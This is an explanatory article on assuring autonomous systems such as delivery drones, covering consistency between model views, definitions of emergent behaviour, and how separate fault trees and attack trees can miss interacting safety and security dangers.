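# Assuring Autonomous Systems with Several Interacting Models: Emergent Behaviour and the Limits of Verification

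## What are model views, and why does one autonomous system need several?

Engineers who build an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a delivery drone, describe it with several models. One sets out what the machine must do, and another describes how it moves. Others cover its computers and sensors, the ways those parts fail, and the ways an attacker could get in. Each model can be sound for its own purpose while the finished machine does something that none of them predicts. Engineers call this emergent behaviour, and it can make a machine unsafe even when every part has passed its tests.

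One example of an autonomous system is a delivery drone that receives a parcel and an address, plans its own route, flies out of its operator's sight, puts the parcel down in a garden and comes home. Drones much like it are already in service. Amazon's MK30 takes off, flies and lands autonomously, at about 67 miles an hour and up to 7.5 miles from its launch point, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Amazon is now extending drone delivery to nearly 500 US cities, Gunn reported in *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* (2026).

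### The drone's five views

*Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, 2021) defines a model as any representation of a system other than the system itself. This includes equations, wiring diagrams and software, though people easily mistake software for the machine. Bakirtzis adds that scientists judge a model by whether it matches the system, whereas engineers judge a system by whether it matches the model. This creates a difficulty for the drone, which has several models to match and cannot match two that contradict each other.

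A model view is a model that keeps what matters for one purpose and leaves out the rest. The drone needs at least these five:

| View | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | What the drone must and must not do, for instance land when the battery runs low | How any part of the drone achieves this |
| Control behaviour | Height, speed and tilt over time, and the equations that turn sensor readings into motor commands | Which processor runs the equations, and what else runs on it |
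| Software and hardware architecture | Sensors, processors, programs, radio links and the connections between them | How the drone moves when a signal arrives late or wrong |
| Fault model | How parts break, how often, and which combinations bring the drone down | Parts that work as specified but do not suit each other; deliberate acts |
| Attack model | Entry points, and an attacker's possible steps from one component to the next | What the drone does in the air once an attacker holds a component |

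Model views are usable because they leave details out. In Bakirtzis's example, a mechanical engineer may know an actuator (a motor or other moving part) thoroughly but know nothing about the electronics except the commands they send. A computer engineer may be in the opposite position. The two can still build one machine if they agree on the interface between their parts.

Views are hard to keep consistent because the same part appears in several of them. *Sheaves as a Means of Maintaining Consistency in Model-based Systems Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an electronic component that draws power in the electrical view, gives off heat in the thermal view and adds weight in the mechanical view. The power in the electrical design has to equal the heat in the thermal design. If someone fits the drone with a faster flight computer and changes only the electrical drawings, the cooling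 will no longer suit it, even though each drawing is still valid on its own.

Working projects use several views at once. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a research workshop report, describes eleven case studies. One is a robotic arm that grasps space debris. Its engineers modelled the hardware and software in AADL, an architecture language, and wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a tool that gives restricted English a precise logical meaning. They checked the system with two further tools, one for proofs and one for monitoring it as it ran. Another case study is a fire-fighting drone, for which engineers modelled the software and the physical platform and generated a simulation from the models.

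### What the engineers have to show

An autonomous system is told what to achieve and works out for itself how to achieve it, according to the working definition in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE. Leahy and colleagues exclude an assembly-line robot because its makers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it does. A drone counts because nobody can list in advance every gust, crane and dog it might meet. Definitions differ on whether autonomy requires artificial intelligence. The British defence laboratory Dstl's definition, in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), includes AI, while Leahy and colleagues hold that an autonomous system need not be particularly intelligent. Their wider definition includes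 a drone with an old-fashioned route planner and no learned parts.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, here chiefly harm from failures and unintended behaviour, such as the drone falling on someone. Security is protection against deliberate attack, such as a stranger sending the drone a false order to land. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A drone with a nearly empty battery is in a hazardous state. It may hurt nobody if it comes down in a ploughed field, but it may hurt someone if it comes down in a school playground at lunchtime.

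Dstl summarises verification as "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?" Suppose the requirements state that the drone must land when its battery falls to 20 percent. Verification checks that it does, while validation checks whether 20 percent is enough to reach safe ground on a cold, windy day. Leahy and colleagues explain that engineers often cannot verify the machine directly, so they verify a model of it instead. The result applies to the real drone only if the model keeps the features relevant to the requirement.

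An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use, such as daytime deliveries in one suburb. Dstl wants the argument to include evidence about how the developers worked, evidence about the product itself, and the results of serious attempts to make the system misbehave. It suspects that anyone who finds no problems has not looked hard enough.

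*Article 3 Definitions* (2009), from a European aviation regulation that the EU has since replaced, defines certification as official recognition that a product, organisation or person complies with the applicable requirements. Some of those requirements are not yet final for the drone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has until 7 December 2026 to issue its final rule on routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the text was still under review. The proposed rule would make crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to drones in some circumstances, and in January the FAA reopened public comment on that provision. Until the FAA settles it, the person writing the drone's requirements view cannot be sure which aircraft the drone has to avoid.

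### Joining models of one kind, and of different kinds

Composition means joining parts or models by a stated rule. Horizontal composition joins models of the same kind. *Compositional Thinking in Cyberphysical Systems Theory* (Bakirtzis, Subrahmanian and Fleming, 2021) illustrates it with a drone modelled as three connected boxes: a sensor, a controller, and the dynamics (how the airframe responds to commands). The sensor sends its reading to the controller, the controller sends a command to the dynamics, and the resulting motion feeds back to the sensor. If every box holds an equation of the same general form, the wiring determines how those equations combine into one for the whole drone.

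A simplified height controller for a drone shows how two models are joined. Let $e$ be the height error, the drone's actual height minus its intended height, and let $u$ be its climb speed. The airframe model is $de/dt = u$, meaning the error changes at the speed the drone climbs. The controller model is $u = -k\,e$, which sets the climb speed in proportion to the error, and $k$ determines how strongly the controller corrects. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the joined model, $de/dt = -k\,e$. This shows that the error decays toward zero for any positive $k$, which an engineer could not infer from either equation alone.

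Bakirtzis calls this kind of composition "largely solved", but it works only if the boxes hold models of the same type or the engineer already knows what joining two types produces. In the drone example, the three researchers therefore had to rewrite the sensor and the controller as trivial functions in the format of the dynamics.

Vertical composition relates models of different kinds. In the control model the sensor is one box that outputs a height, while in the architecture it is a laser rangefinder, a driver program, a data cable and a share of a processor's time. To relate the two, someone has to state which hardware and software implement the box, and which of their properties (delay, accuracy, range) the control equations depend on. The rule for substituting one equation into another does not apply here, because the architecture diagram contains no equations of motion.

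Bakirtzis and Topcu (2022), in *AlgebraicSystems*, describe a "semantic gap" between such models. They observe that most research on composition stays within one formalism. Some researchers compose models of behaviour, others compose requirements, and few relate the results. Yet safety and security depend on all the models together, and nobody can establish the behaviour of the whole by examining the parts in isolation. The paper proposes a remedy from category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how structures map onto one another. It is a short statement of a research programme, and it asserts the gap without measuring it or tracing any failure to it.

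Bakirtzis and colleagues also describe the links between views as ad hoc or "quasi-formal", and say that engineers usually make them through shared naming conventions. *What Is a System?* (2026) lists traceability links, transformation rules and constraints, which engineers need because they define the models independently. A traceability link records, for example, that a certain requirement belongs to a certain component. Engineers can use it to find where to look after a change, but they still have to work out what the change does. *Sheaves as a Means of Maintaining Consistency in Model-based Systems Engineering* finds that existing methods neither define what consistency between views means nor prove that their checks are enough.

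Each of these works proposes its own formalism, which creates some incentive to find fault with present practice. Leahy and colleagues have no formalism to promote, and their group includes people from industry and government as well as universities. They give the example of a rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. The rule involves how the vehicle perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it decides, and how it carries out the decision, and each of these has its own kind of model. They write that verification within one of these models may be feasible but that crossing from one to the next is "non-trivial", a milder judgment that points to the same gap.

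### How two views drift apart

The height control above assumed that the sensor reports instantly. Real readings arrive late by some delay $\tau$, so the drone corrects the error it had a moment ago, and the joined model becomes

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t-\tau).$$

By a standard result of control theory, the error now dies away only if $k\tau$ is less than $\pi/2$, about 1.57.

Suppose the control engineer picks $k = 4$ per second for a laser rangefinder whose readings are 0.05 seconds old. (These figures are invented.) Then $k\tau = 0.2$, and a height error shrinks smoothly to a tenth of its size in about half a second. A year later, the hardware team replaces the rangefinder with a camera and a program that works out height from the images. The new unit is lighter and more accurate, but its readings are half a second old. The team updates the architecture view, but nobody updates the control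 model, which still assumes a delay of 0.05 seconds.

Now $k\tau = 2$. The drone climbs past the right height, then sinks too far. In this simple model, each swing is almost twice as wide as the last, and a full swing takes 1.9 seconds. A real drone would reach the limits of its motors or hit the ground. The control model still contains the old delay, so it still yields a proof of stability. The architecture view is correct and up to date, and the fault model shows no fault because no part has broken. To find the problem, someone has to compare the delay in the architecture view with the delay assumed in the control model.

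Engineers customarily handle delay by dividing the work, as *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) describes. The control designer compensates for a fixed delay, and the system designer schedules the computing so that the delay really is fixed. In effect, the two views share one agreed value for the delay. This is harder to maintain when computing time varies a lot from one reading to the next, as it does in controllers that rely on cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar, all of which a drone is likely to carry. Sharing a processor among several programs makes the problem worse. According to *Details and Proofs for: Stability Analysis of Multivariable Digital Control Systems with Uncertain Timing* (2019), practitioners often just assume that the timing errors are too small to matter, and often they are. *Real-Time scheduling* cites studies in which controllers tolerated some fluctuation in delay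 with no evident loss of performance, and in the example above a delay of 0.1 seconds would cause the drone to overshoot slightly at most.

Something similar happened on Mars on 22 May 2021. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter was 54 seconds into its sixth flight when its navigation system lost one camera image, and every later image carried the wrong timestamp. The navigation algorithm used each timestamp to predict where features on the ground should appear, then corrected its estimate of the helicopter's motion if they appeared elsewhere. With the wrong timestamps, it kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter rocked back and forth by more than 20 degrees but landed within about five metres of its target. In NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, chief pilot Håvard Grip credits a generous stability margin, designed to tolerate timing errors, and an earlier decision to ignore the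 camera in the last moments before touchdown. The parallel is imperfect because the cause was a glitch in flight, not a redesign on the ground. But the images themselves were usable, and the wrong timestamps were enough to upset control of the helicopter.

### What autonomy adds

A stale sensor reading would also affect an ordinary autopilot. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that many of the difficulties they list also affect conventional systems, but argue that these problems matter more when a machine makes decisions with little or no human oversight.

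In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) divides autonomy into five functions: perception, "reflection" (building and updating a model of the surroundings), choosing goals, planning, and self-adaptation. A thermostat has none of them. It switches at two fixed temperatures, and its input needs no interpreting. The drone has to recognise a washing line, add it to its picture of the garden, decide whether to deliver or turn back, and plan a descent. That picture is another model of the drone's world, and no engineer wrote it or can review it before the flight. Leahy and colleagues say it is not clear how to verify that such a model matches the actual surroundings.

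Decisions made in flight also determine which weaknesses matter. A half-metre swing in height is harmless at cruising altitude but dangerous between two balconies, and the route planner chooses the path on the day.

Many autonomous systems also contain learned components, which developers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. Dstl notes that training data partly expresses the requirements, since a set of labelled pictures serves as a definition of what counts as an obstacle. Part of the drone's requirements view is then a collection of images, which nobody can read as a sentence and trace to a component. Farrell and colleagues describe one way such a component can fail, in which a system recognises a person in an advertisement on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. They report that researchers have made progress in analysing neural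 networks on their own, but that using the results in guarantees about a whole system remains an open problem.

Engineers also have to model the system's surroundings, but they cannot model what they have not thought of, and Leahy and colleagues expect that something will inevitably differ from what the designers foresaw. According to Farrell and colleagues, most deployed systems work only within an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions under which their makers expect them to be reliable. For the drone, that might mean daylight, light wind and streets that the company has already mapped. The workshop's participants consider such limits sensible engineering in many cases, but they warn that results obtained inside the limits may not hold outside them. A company that takes its drones to a windier city may therefore have to repeat verification work.

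## What does emergent behaviour mean in an engineered system?

When the drone with the outdated control model starts to swing up and down, its behaviour is emergent in an engineering sense, because the descriptions its engineers chose for its parts, taken separately, do not predict it. Philosophers, complexity scientists and engineers have also defined emergence in other ways, some of which would exclude the drone's behaviour.

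The broadest definitions of emergence cover any property that a whole has but none of its parts have. Adcock, Jackson and colleagues give the example of ammonia, a pungent gas that forms from two odourless ones, in *Emergence*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers. A drone's ability to fly would count too, since no propeller or battery can fly alone. But almost everything meets these definitions. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) points out in *Varieties of Emergence* that file cabinets and decks of cards also have properties that their parts lack, and people who talk about emergence presumably mean something more interesting than that.

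### Weak and strong emergence

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives a narrower definition. It concerns systems made of small parts that change over time according to a rule. A large-scale feature made up of the parts' states is weakly emergent if someone can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions (such as the starting state) "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule step by step. If a formula gives the state at step one million without the steps in between, the feature is not weakly emergent.

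Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a moment earlier, and a live cell survives only if two or three were. Some patterns are easy to predict. The "glider", a group of five live cells, regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so on an otherwise empty grid it will have moved a thousand cells after 4,000 steps. The "R pentomino" also has five cells, but it boils over into irregular debris and throws off gliders. Bedau asks whether it grows for ever and knows of no way to find out except to run it. (It settles down after 1,103 steps.)

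Bedau insists that this has nothing to do with ignorance. The player knows the whole rule and the exact starting pattern, and even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain adds the condition that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description shorter than a full listing captures them. This condition excludes random-looking noise that happens to be hard to predict. It matters less for safety, because a crash does the same damage whether or not it has a compact description.

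Chalmers uses "weak emergence" more loosely, for anything unexpected given the low-level rules. A lone glider fits this definition better than Bedau's, since few people would guess it from the rules but anyone can calculate its path after seeing it once. A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the truths about the lower level, even in principle. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, likewise separates a weak form of emergence, which is compatible with the view that everything is physical, from a strong form, which is not.

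None of these philosophers offers a machine's malfunction as an example of strong emergence. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, argue for strong emergence from the fact that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. But a drone's computer has finite memory and its flights end, so this result does not apply directly. If a drone's crash were strongly emergent, even a complete model of its parts could not have predicted it, so the failure to predict it would not be a fault in the model.

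The terms "weak emergence" and "strong emergence" also cause confusion because engineers and philosophers can use them differently. Adcock and colleagues report that some systems engineers call emergence weak when designers expect and allow for it, and strong when it surprises them. An engineer who reports strong emergence after a drone's test flight may mean only that the team did not expect the behaviour, but a philosopher could read this as a claim that the drone's physics cannot explain it.

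### New at the level of the whole

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues sought a definition of emergence that does not depend on the observer. They write about systems that engineers build by joining machines that combine computers with physical processes. They call something the whole has or does emergent exactly when it is "of a new kind" compared with the non-relational phenomena of the parts, which are what each part has or does in isolation. A phenomenon is of a new kind if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the isolated parts. They call anything else resultant. A drone's weight, for example, is resultant because it is the sum of its parts' weights.

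Their clearest example is deadlock in a program that sells seats. The program has two locks, one on the money and one on the seats, and only one process can hold each lock at a time. Processes of type A take the money lock and then the seat lock, while processes of type B take them in the opposite order. Any number of processes of the same type can run together without trouble. When both types run together, an A process can take the money lock just as a B process takes the seat lock. Each then waits for ever for the lock the other holds. The concept of "waiting for ever on each other" does not apply to a single process.

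Deadlock is still emergent under this definition, although engineers had fully explained it by about 1970. Kopetz and colleagues also call it unpredictable even in theory, because nobody can foresee which of two simultaneous requests the hardware will serve first. They are right about when a deadlock will occur. But safety usually depends on whether one can occur at all, which is easier to answer, and an engineer can often do so by reading the order in which the programs take their locks. If every process takes the money lock first, these two locks cannot produce a deadlock.

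Much emergence is wanted, because people combine systems to get services that no part provides alone. In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, Fromm counts even the ordinary function of a clock as a simple, intended kind. Kopetz and colleagues give the example of computers that keep a shared time by exchanging clock readings and correcting their own clocks. Tolerating $k$ faulty clocks requires at least $3k+1$ clocks in total, so a group of four can keep good time when one fails, a fault tolerance that no single clock has.

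Kopetz and colleagues give an example of unwanted emergent behaviour that starts with a serious fault in a factory. The fault sets off many alarms, and their messages slow the network. Senders that receive no acknowledgement in time resend their messages, which slows the network further until it collapses. The resending rule is sensible for each sender, but it creates a loop in which the added load causes more resending. Kopetz and colleagues suspect that such loops between parts and whole are a common source of emergence. Tyszberowicz and Faitelson (2020), in *Emergence in cyber-physical systems*, find the same pattern in navigation apps that divert every driver from a blocked road onto the same narrow one.

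Emergent behaviour can be wanted or harmful, and the designers may or may not have expected it. Shared time is wanted and expected, while behaviour that helps unexpectedly is good luck. Deadlock is harmful, but programmers now expect it and have standard ways to prevent it. When it first appeared, it was both harmful and unexpected, and Kopetz and colleagues treat this combination as the real problem for safety. They hope engineers will turn more and more unexpected harms into expected ones. Because "expected" describes what people know, a behaviour can go from unexpected to expected without any change in the machine.

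### Rushby's objection

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, suspects in *On Emergent Misbehavior* (slides prepared with Kopetz's help) that the word "emergence" is "more glitter than substance". He argues that emergence is always relative to a model. A traffic jam looks emergent if the model only has cars that drive at their own speeds. If we add the rule that a fast car stuck behind a slow one has to brake, the jam follows from the model. Once explained in this way, the jam is resultant rather than emergent. On this view, behaviour is called weakly emergent because current theories are too weak to explain it.

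This does not fully answer Bedau, because we already have a theory of the Game of Life. It works better for machines, where engineers usually lack some of the facts. Rushby is interested in failures "not predicted from their components, interactions, or design". He thinks most of these are probably just unexpected, and describes two ways they can happen in a system that engineers have verified.

Emergent behaviour can mean a failure to meet a requirement that nobody anticipated. Engineers verify properties P, Q and R, but the system fails because it lacks another property, S. S is easy to overlook when describing it requires terms that the component specifications don't use. For example, a car as a whole should avoid collisions, but "collision" is not a term used in specifying its brakes.

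The other is an unanticipated interaction. Write $A \parallel B \vdash P$ for "A and B, running together, have property P". Engineers may have verified

$$A \parallel B \vdash P \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \parallel C \vdash Q,$$

and still find that

$$A \parallel B \parallel C \nvdash P.$$

Suppose a delivery drone has a flight controller, a height sensor and a program that recognises the delivery spot. The controller and sensor hold the drone at the right height, and the controller and recognition program put the parcel down in the right place. When all three run on one processor, the recognition program takes so much computing time that the height readings arrive late. The drone then fails to hold the right height, although the recognition program does everything it must do to place the parcel correctly. Rushby gives this problem as the reason the FAA certifies only complete aircraft and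 engines.

He attributes all such failures to ignorance of the requirements that will matter, of everything a component can do, or of how components affect one another. He questions the term but is concerned about the failures, which he expects to be widespread. He allows that it may help to treat them as a separate kind in very complicated systems.

### What the definitions change for an assessor

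The choice of definition affects what an assessor should ask for when deciding whether an assurance case is good enough. The swinging drone is useful for testing definitions. Its height control was stable only while $k\tau$, the correction strength times the sensor delay, stayed below a limit, and the new sensor raised $k\tau$ above that limit.

| Definition | Is the swinging emergent? | What an assessor would ask for in such cases |
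|---|---|---|
| Bedau's weak emergence | No, because the limit on $k\tau$ predicts it without a simulation | Where no such formula exists, simulations, and reasons to think they cover enough conditions |
| Chalmers's weak emergence | Yes, because the team did not expect it | A record of what the team expected, to compare with tests |
| Strong emergence | No, because it follows from the equations and the delay | Nothing, as no model of the parts could help |
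| Kopetz and colleagues | Probably, because neither the controller nor the airframe swings by itself | Requirements and tests for the whole drone, in terms that suit the whole |
| Rushby's emergent misbehaviour | Yes, as a failure from an overlooked assumption | The assumptions behind each model, checked against the other models |

The word "probably" is needed because deciding what counts as a new kind takes judgement. The descriptions of both parts include height and speed but not sustained swinging.

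Rushby's row is the most useful one for this drone. The team could have found the problem by comparing documents, so calling the behaviour emergent does not excuse them. For something like the R pentomino, that would not have been enough, and somebody would have had to run the system or a simulation of it. When told that a failure was emergent, an assessor therefore needs to know whether the models lacked a fact or contained all the facts but nobody had worked out their consequences.

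In engineering, whether behaviour counts as emergent also depends on which descriptions of the system the engineers chose. The claim "We found no emergent behaviour" is therefore incomplete unless the team states in the assurance case which models it used to form its expectations.

### Veils and generative effects

Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena*, express this dependence on a description mathematically. They start with a collection of systems and a way to join them. The joined system $S_1 \vee S_2$ contains the rules of both $S_1$ and $S_2$. They argue that joining alone produces no surprises, since it only yields another system, and that surprises also require a choice of what to observe.

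They call this choice a veil, written $\Phi$. It maps each system $S$ to $\Phi(S)$, the part that stays visible, and hides everything else. A veil has to meet two conditions:

- If one system is a subsystem of another, then what is visible of the smaller one is contained in what is visible of the larger one.
- For every possible observation there is a single simplest system that would account for it.

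Observations can be joined as well, by the same symbol. A veil has a generative effect when, for some pair of systems,

$$\Phi(S_1 \vee S_2) \neq \Phi(S_1) \vee \Phi(S_2).$$

The left side is the observation of the joined systems, and the right side is the result of observing each system separately and then joining the observations. If the two differ, the separate observations do not account for what the whole does.

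Their example needs only two parts, A and B. In the drone, A could be the cooling fan and B the flight computer. Both start out working, and a part that fails stays failed. The systems are

- $S_1$: if A fails, B fails.
- $S_2$: A fails.

Let $\Phi(S)$ be the set of parts that have failed once everything has settled. In $S_1$ nothing ever makes A fail, so the rule never comes into play and $\Phi(S_1)$ is the empty set. In $S_2$ only A fails, so $\Phi(S_2) = \{A\}$. Joining these observations means taking every part that appears in either of them, which gives

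$$\Phi(S_1) \vee \Phi(S_2) = \{\,\} \cup \{A\} = \{A\}.$$

The joined system $S_1 \vee S_2$ has both rules. A fails because of $S_2$, and then B fails because of $S_1$:

$$\Phi(S_1 \vee S_2) = \{A, B\}.$$

An engineer with two separate lists of failures would expect to lose the fan and would lose the flight computer as well.

The veil's second condition helps to locate what the observation left out. The simplest system that accounts for "no failures" has no rules, and under this veil $S_1$ looks exactly like that empty system. But joining the empty system to $S_2$ leads to the failure of A alone, while joining $S_1$ to $S_2$ leads to the failure of both. The observation left out a rule in $S_1$ that has no visible effect until another system triggers it.

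*Generativity and Interactional Effects* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019), a companion overview, gives further examples, one of which can be read as a security problem. Suppose a system has four components, and an arrow from one to another means that an attacker who controls the first can get into the second. One diagram has the arrows 1→2 and 3→4, and a second has 2→3 and 4→1. Each diagram alone allows two routes, so a list made from both has four. But the combined arrows form a ring, so an attacker can get from any component to any other, which makes twelve routes.

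### What a richer view removes

Suppose the engineers keep the rules as well as the list of failed parts. In the extreme case, the veil hides nothing and $\Phi(S) = S$. Both sides of the comparison are then $S_1 \vee S_2$, and the generative effect disappears. The fan and the computer still fail as before, and only what the engineers wrote down has changed. Adam and Dahleh conclude that such effects belong to the perspective and are not intrinsic to the system. Similarly, the drone's swinging surprises anyone whose control model has the old value of the sensor delay $\tau$, but anyone who puts in the new value would routinely predict it.

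However, observing more of a system does not always reduce these effects. A veil that hides everything also has none, because there are no observations left to disagree. If the engineers in the example watch only the fan, they observe no failure in $S_1$, a fan failure in $S_2$ and a fan failure in the joined system. These observations match, but the engineers miss the failure of the flight computer. A test report may therefore contain no surprises because the models are good or because the tests measured few things.

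Adam and Dahleh also give a test for how much detail a view needs. Two systems count as the same only if swapping one for the other never changes the observation, whatever partner they are joined to. The view must keep any difference that this test reveals. In the failure example, it must keep every consequence of the rules, because if two sets of rules have different consequences, some combination of initial failures will bring the difference out. Engineers can keep less detail in practice, because they know something about which partners a part will be joined to. The overview sketches another approach, which extracts from each system a smaller mathematical object that records its potential to cause effects. It works this approach out for the question of whether a path connects two points in a network.

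The theory's first condition creates a limit that matters for safety, because joining more rules to a system can only add to what is visible. In the failure example, new rules can add failures but never prevent one. An engineer therefore cannot represent a backup fan, which exists to prevent a failure, by joining another system. The engineer has to change the flight computer's rule to "if both fans fail, B fails".

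### When nothing is hidden

The Game of Life is a harder test for the claim that a richer view removes emergence. Its rules fit in two sentences and the player sees every cell. A veil that hides nothing produces no generative effects, yet people still had to run the R pentomino to find out what it would do. The full view provides the joined rules, but someone still has to work out their consequences.

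This is easy in the fan example. Failed parts never recover, so each round of the calculation either adds a failure or ends the process, and Adam and Dahleh show that a system with $n$ parts settles within $n$ rounds. Cells in the Game of Life can die and come back, so no such limit applies. Conway showed that patterns in the game can carry out any computation. Tyszberowicz and Faitelson point out that a method that could always tell whether a given pattern will appear could therefore also tell whether any program will stop. No such method can exist, so they infer that no general theory can predict emergence in every kind of system.

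The only option left is to run the game and wait. If the pattern appears, that answers the question, but if it has not appeared yet, it still might. This does not help an assessor who wants to know that a dangerous state will never appear. A drone is easier to assess than an infinite grid because its flights are limited in time and engineers have formulas for many of its properties, such as the limit on $k\tau$. Where they have no formula, there are far too many combinations of wind, timing and obstacles to run one by one.

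"Emergent" covers two difficulties that call for different work. The flight computer's failure and the drone's swinging came from facts left out of a model, and adding those facts makes both predictable. The R pentomino would stay unpredictable even if the model included every fact. A real drone can present both difficulties, and fixing the first tends to worsen the second, because each detail engineers add to a model makes its consequences harder to compute. Rushby notes that some complex systems have no accurate description simpler than the system itself. Engineers therefore have to leave things out, and safety and security teams will often leave out different things.

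## How can separate safety and security models miss a danger?

Safety engineers often trace a failure back to its causes with a fault tree, and security engineers use a similar-looking diagram, an attack tree, to trace a successful attack back to its steps. Even if a drone has a good tree of each kind, both can miss a danger that starts with a harmless fault, triggers a security measure and ends with a safety measure.

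### Fault trees and attack trees

A fault tree starts from a top event, the failure that the engineers want to prevent. They break it down through gates until they reach basic events, which they do not analyse further. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything below it happens, while the event above an OR gate needs just one. Suppose a delivery drone falls if its flight computer fails ($F$) or if both of its batteries fail ($B_1$ and $B_2$). With $\vee$ now standing for "or" and $\wedge$ for "and", the top event is

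$$T = F \vee (B_1 \wedge B_2).$$

A cut set is a combination of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one of those events would prevent the top event. This drone has two minimal cut sets, $\{F\}$ and $\{B_1, B_2\}$. The first is the more worrying design weakness because a single failure brings the drone down.

*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) dates fault trees to the early 1960s and attack trees to the 1990s. The top event of an attack tree is the attacker's goal, and its basic events are single attack steps. If a stranger can take over the drone either by stealing the operator's password or by both copying a key and getting within radio range, the tree has the same shape as the one above. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) uses the term "minimal attack" for a set of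 steps that succeeds but would fail if any one were removed. It notes that ordinary attack trees are coherent, meaning that an extra step never spoils a successful attack. The same holds for fault trees with only AND and OR gates, so neither kind can express a danger that arises because something did not happen.

### The same gate, calculated differently

Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga (2021), in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, find that the two kinds of tree have similar structures but that engineers analyse and measure them differently. Take an OR gate with two branches, one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.5. In a fault tree, either event can happen by chance and so can both. If they are independent, the probability of at least one is

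$$0.2 + 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6.$$

In an attack tree, the usual value is the larger of the two, $\max(0.2, 0.5) = 0.5$, because the attacker takes the best route.

The two numbers measure different things. The attack tree's 0.5 assumes that the attacker gets one try. If the attacker can try both routes, with independent chances of success, the probability of success is 0.6 again. A safety team that copies the 0.5 into its fault tree as the probability of a basic event also adopts the one-try assumption, which is not visible in the number.

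Faults can also change what the attacker chooses to do. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives an example of a system that shuts down if either of its two components stops working. Each component stops working only if it develops a fault, which has a probability of 0.5, and an attacker also spends 10 units of money or effort on it. An attacker who has to choose before seeing any faults can spend 10 units for a 0.5 chance of success or 20 units for a 0.75 chance. An attacker who can see the faults first can attack a component that is already faulty, which gives the same 0.75 chance for at most 10 units. A status report that helps the maintenance crew can therefore halve the most an attacker has to spend for that chance, even though the components are no weaker. Separate fault and attack trees miss this danger because neither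 includes both the faults and the attacker's response to them.

### Four interactions

Kolb and colleagues compare formalisms by four interactions between safety and security, which they credit to Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues (2015), in *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems*. Arnaboldi and Aspinall (2022), in *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties*, define them in much the same way:

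- Conditional dependency means that safety depends on security, or the reverse. The drone's landing program protects people only if no stranger can rewrite it.
- Mutual reinforcement means that safety measures contribute to security and the reverse. A check that rejects altered software keeps out an attacker's code as well as files damaged in transmission.
- Antagonism means that requirements or measures conflict when taken together. A password keeps strangers away from the drone's controls, but it also slows down a technician in an emergency.
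- Independence means that the two do not affect each other, as with a worn propeller bearing and a weak password on a customer's account.

Safety and security teams lose nothing by working separately if everything one team deals with is independent of what the other deals with. But neither team can establish this from its own models, so someone has to compare them.

### The locked door

The standard example of antagonism is a door that can trap people in a fire if it is locked and let burglars in if it is unlocked. The safety team's fault tree has the minimal cut set {fire, door locked}, and the security team's attack tree has {burglar, door unlocked}. The safety team can eliminate its cut set by leaving the door unlocked, and the security team can eliminate its own by locking it, but each fix causes the event that the other team wanted to prevent.

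Drawing both trees on one sheet is not enough to fix this. As Kolb and colleagues note, the standard calculation treats all basic events as independent. If "locked" and "unlocked" are separate basic events with a probability of 0.5 each, the calculation gives a 25 percent chance that the door is both locked and unlocked. The engineers have to enter one event as the opposite of the other, which takes a NOT gate. Ordinary fault and attack trees lack this gate.

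Kolb and colleagues also model the door in Event-B, a language in which designers develop a system in stages and prove that it meets its requirements. Let $f = 1$ mean that there is a fire, $b = 1$ that there is a burglar, and $d = 1$ that the door is open, with 0 for the opposite in each case. The two requirements are

$$f = 1 \Rightarrow d = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = 1 \Rightarrow d = 0.$$

Since $d$ cannot be 1 and 0 at the same time, the requirements can both hold only if

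$$f = 0 \;\vee\; b = 0.$$

This assumes that a fire and a burglary never happen at the same time, which Kolb and colleagues consider unrealistic. The model turns a conflict between two teams into an explicit assumption that somebody can reject, although it does not solve the problem.

Builders often avoid the conflict with a push bar, which opens the door from the inside only. The variable $d$ cannot describe such a door because it does not distinguish people leaving from people trying to get in. Part of the conflict therefore came from describing the door too simply.

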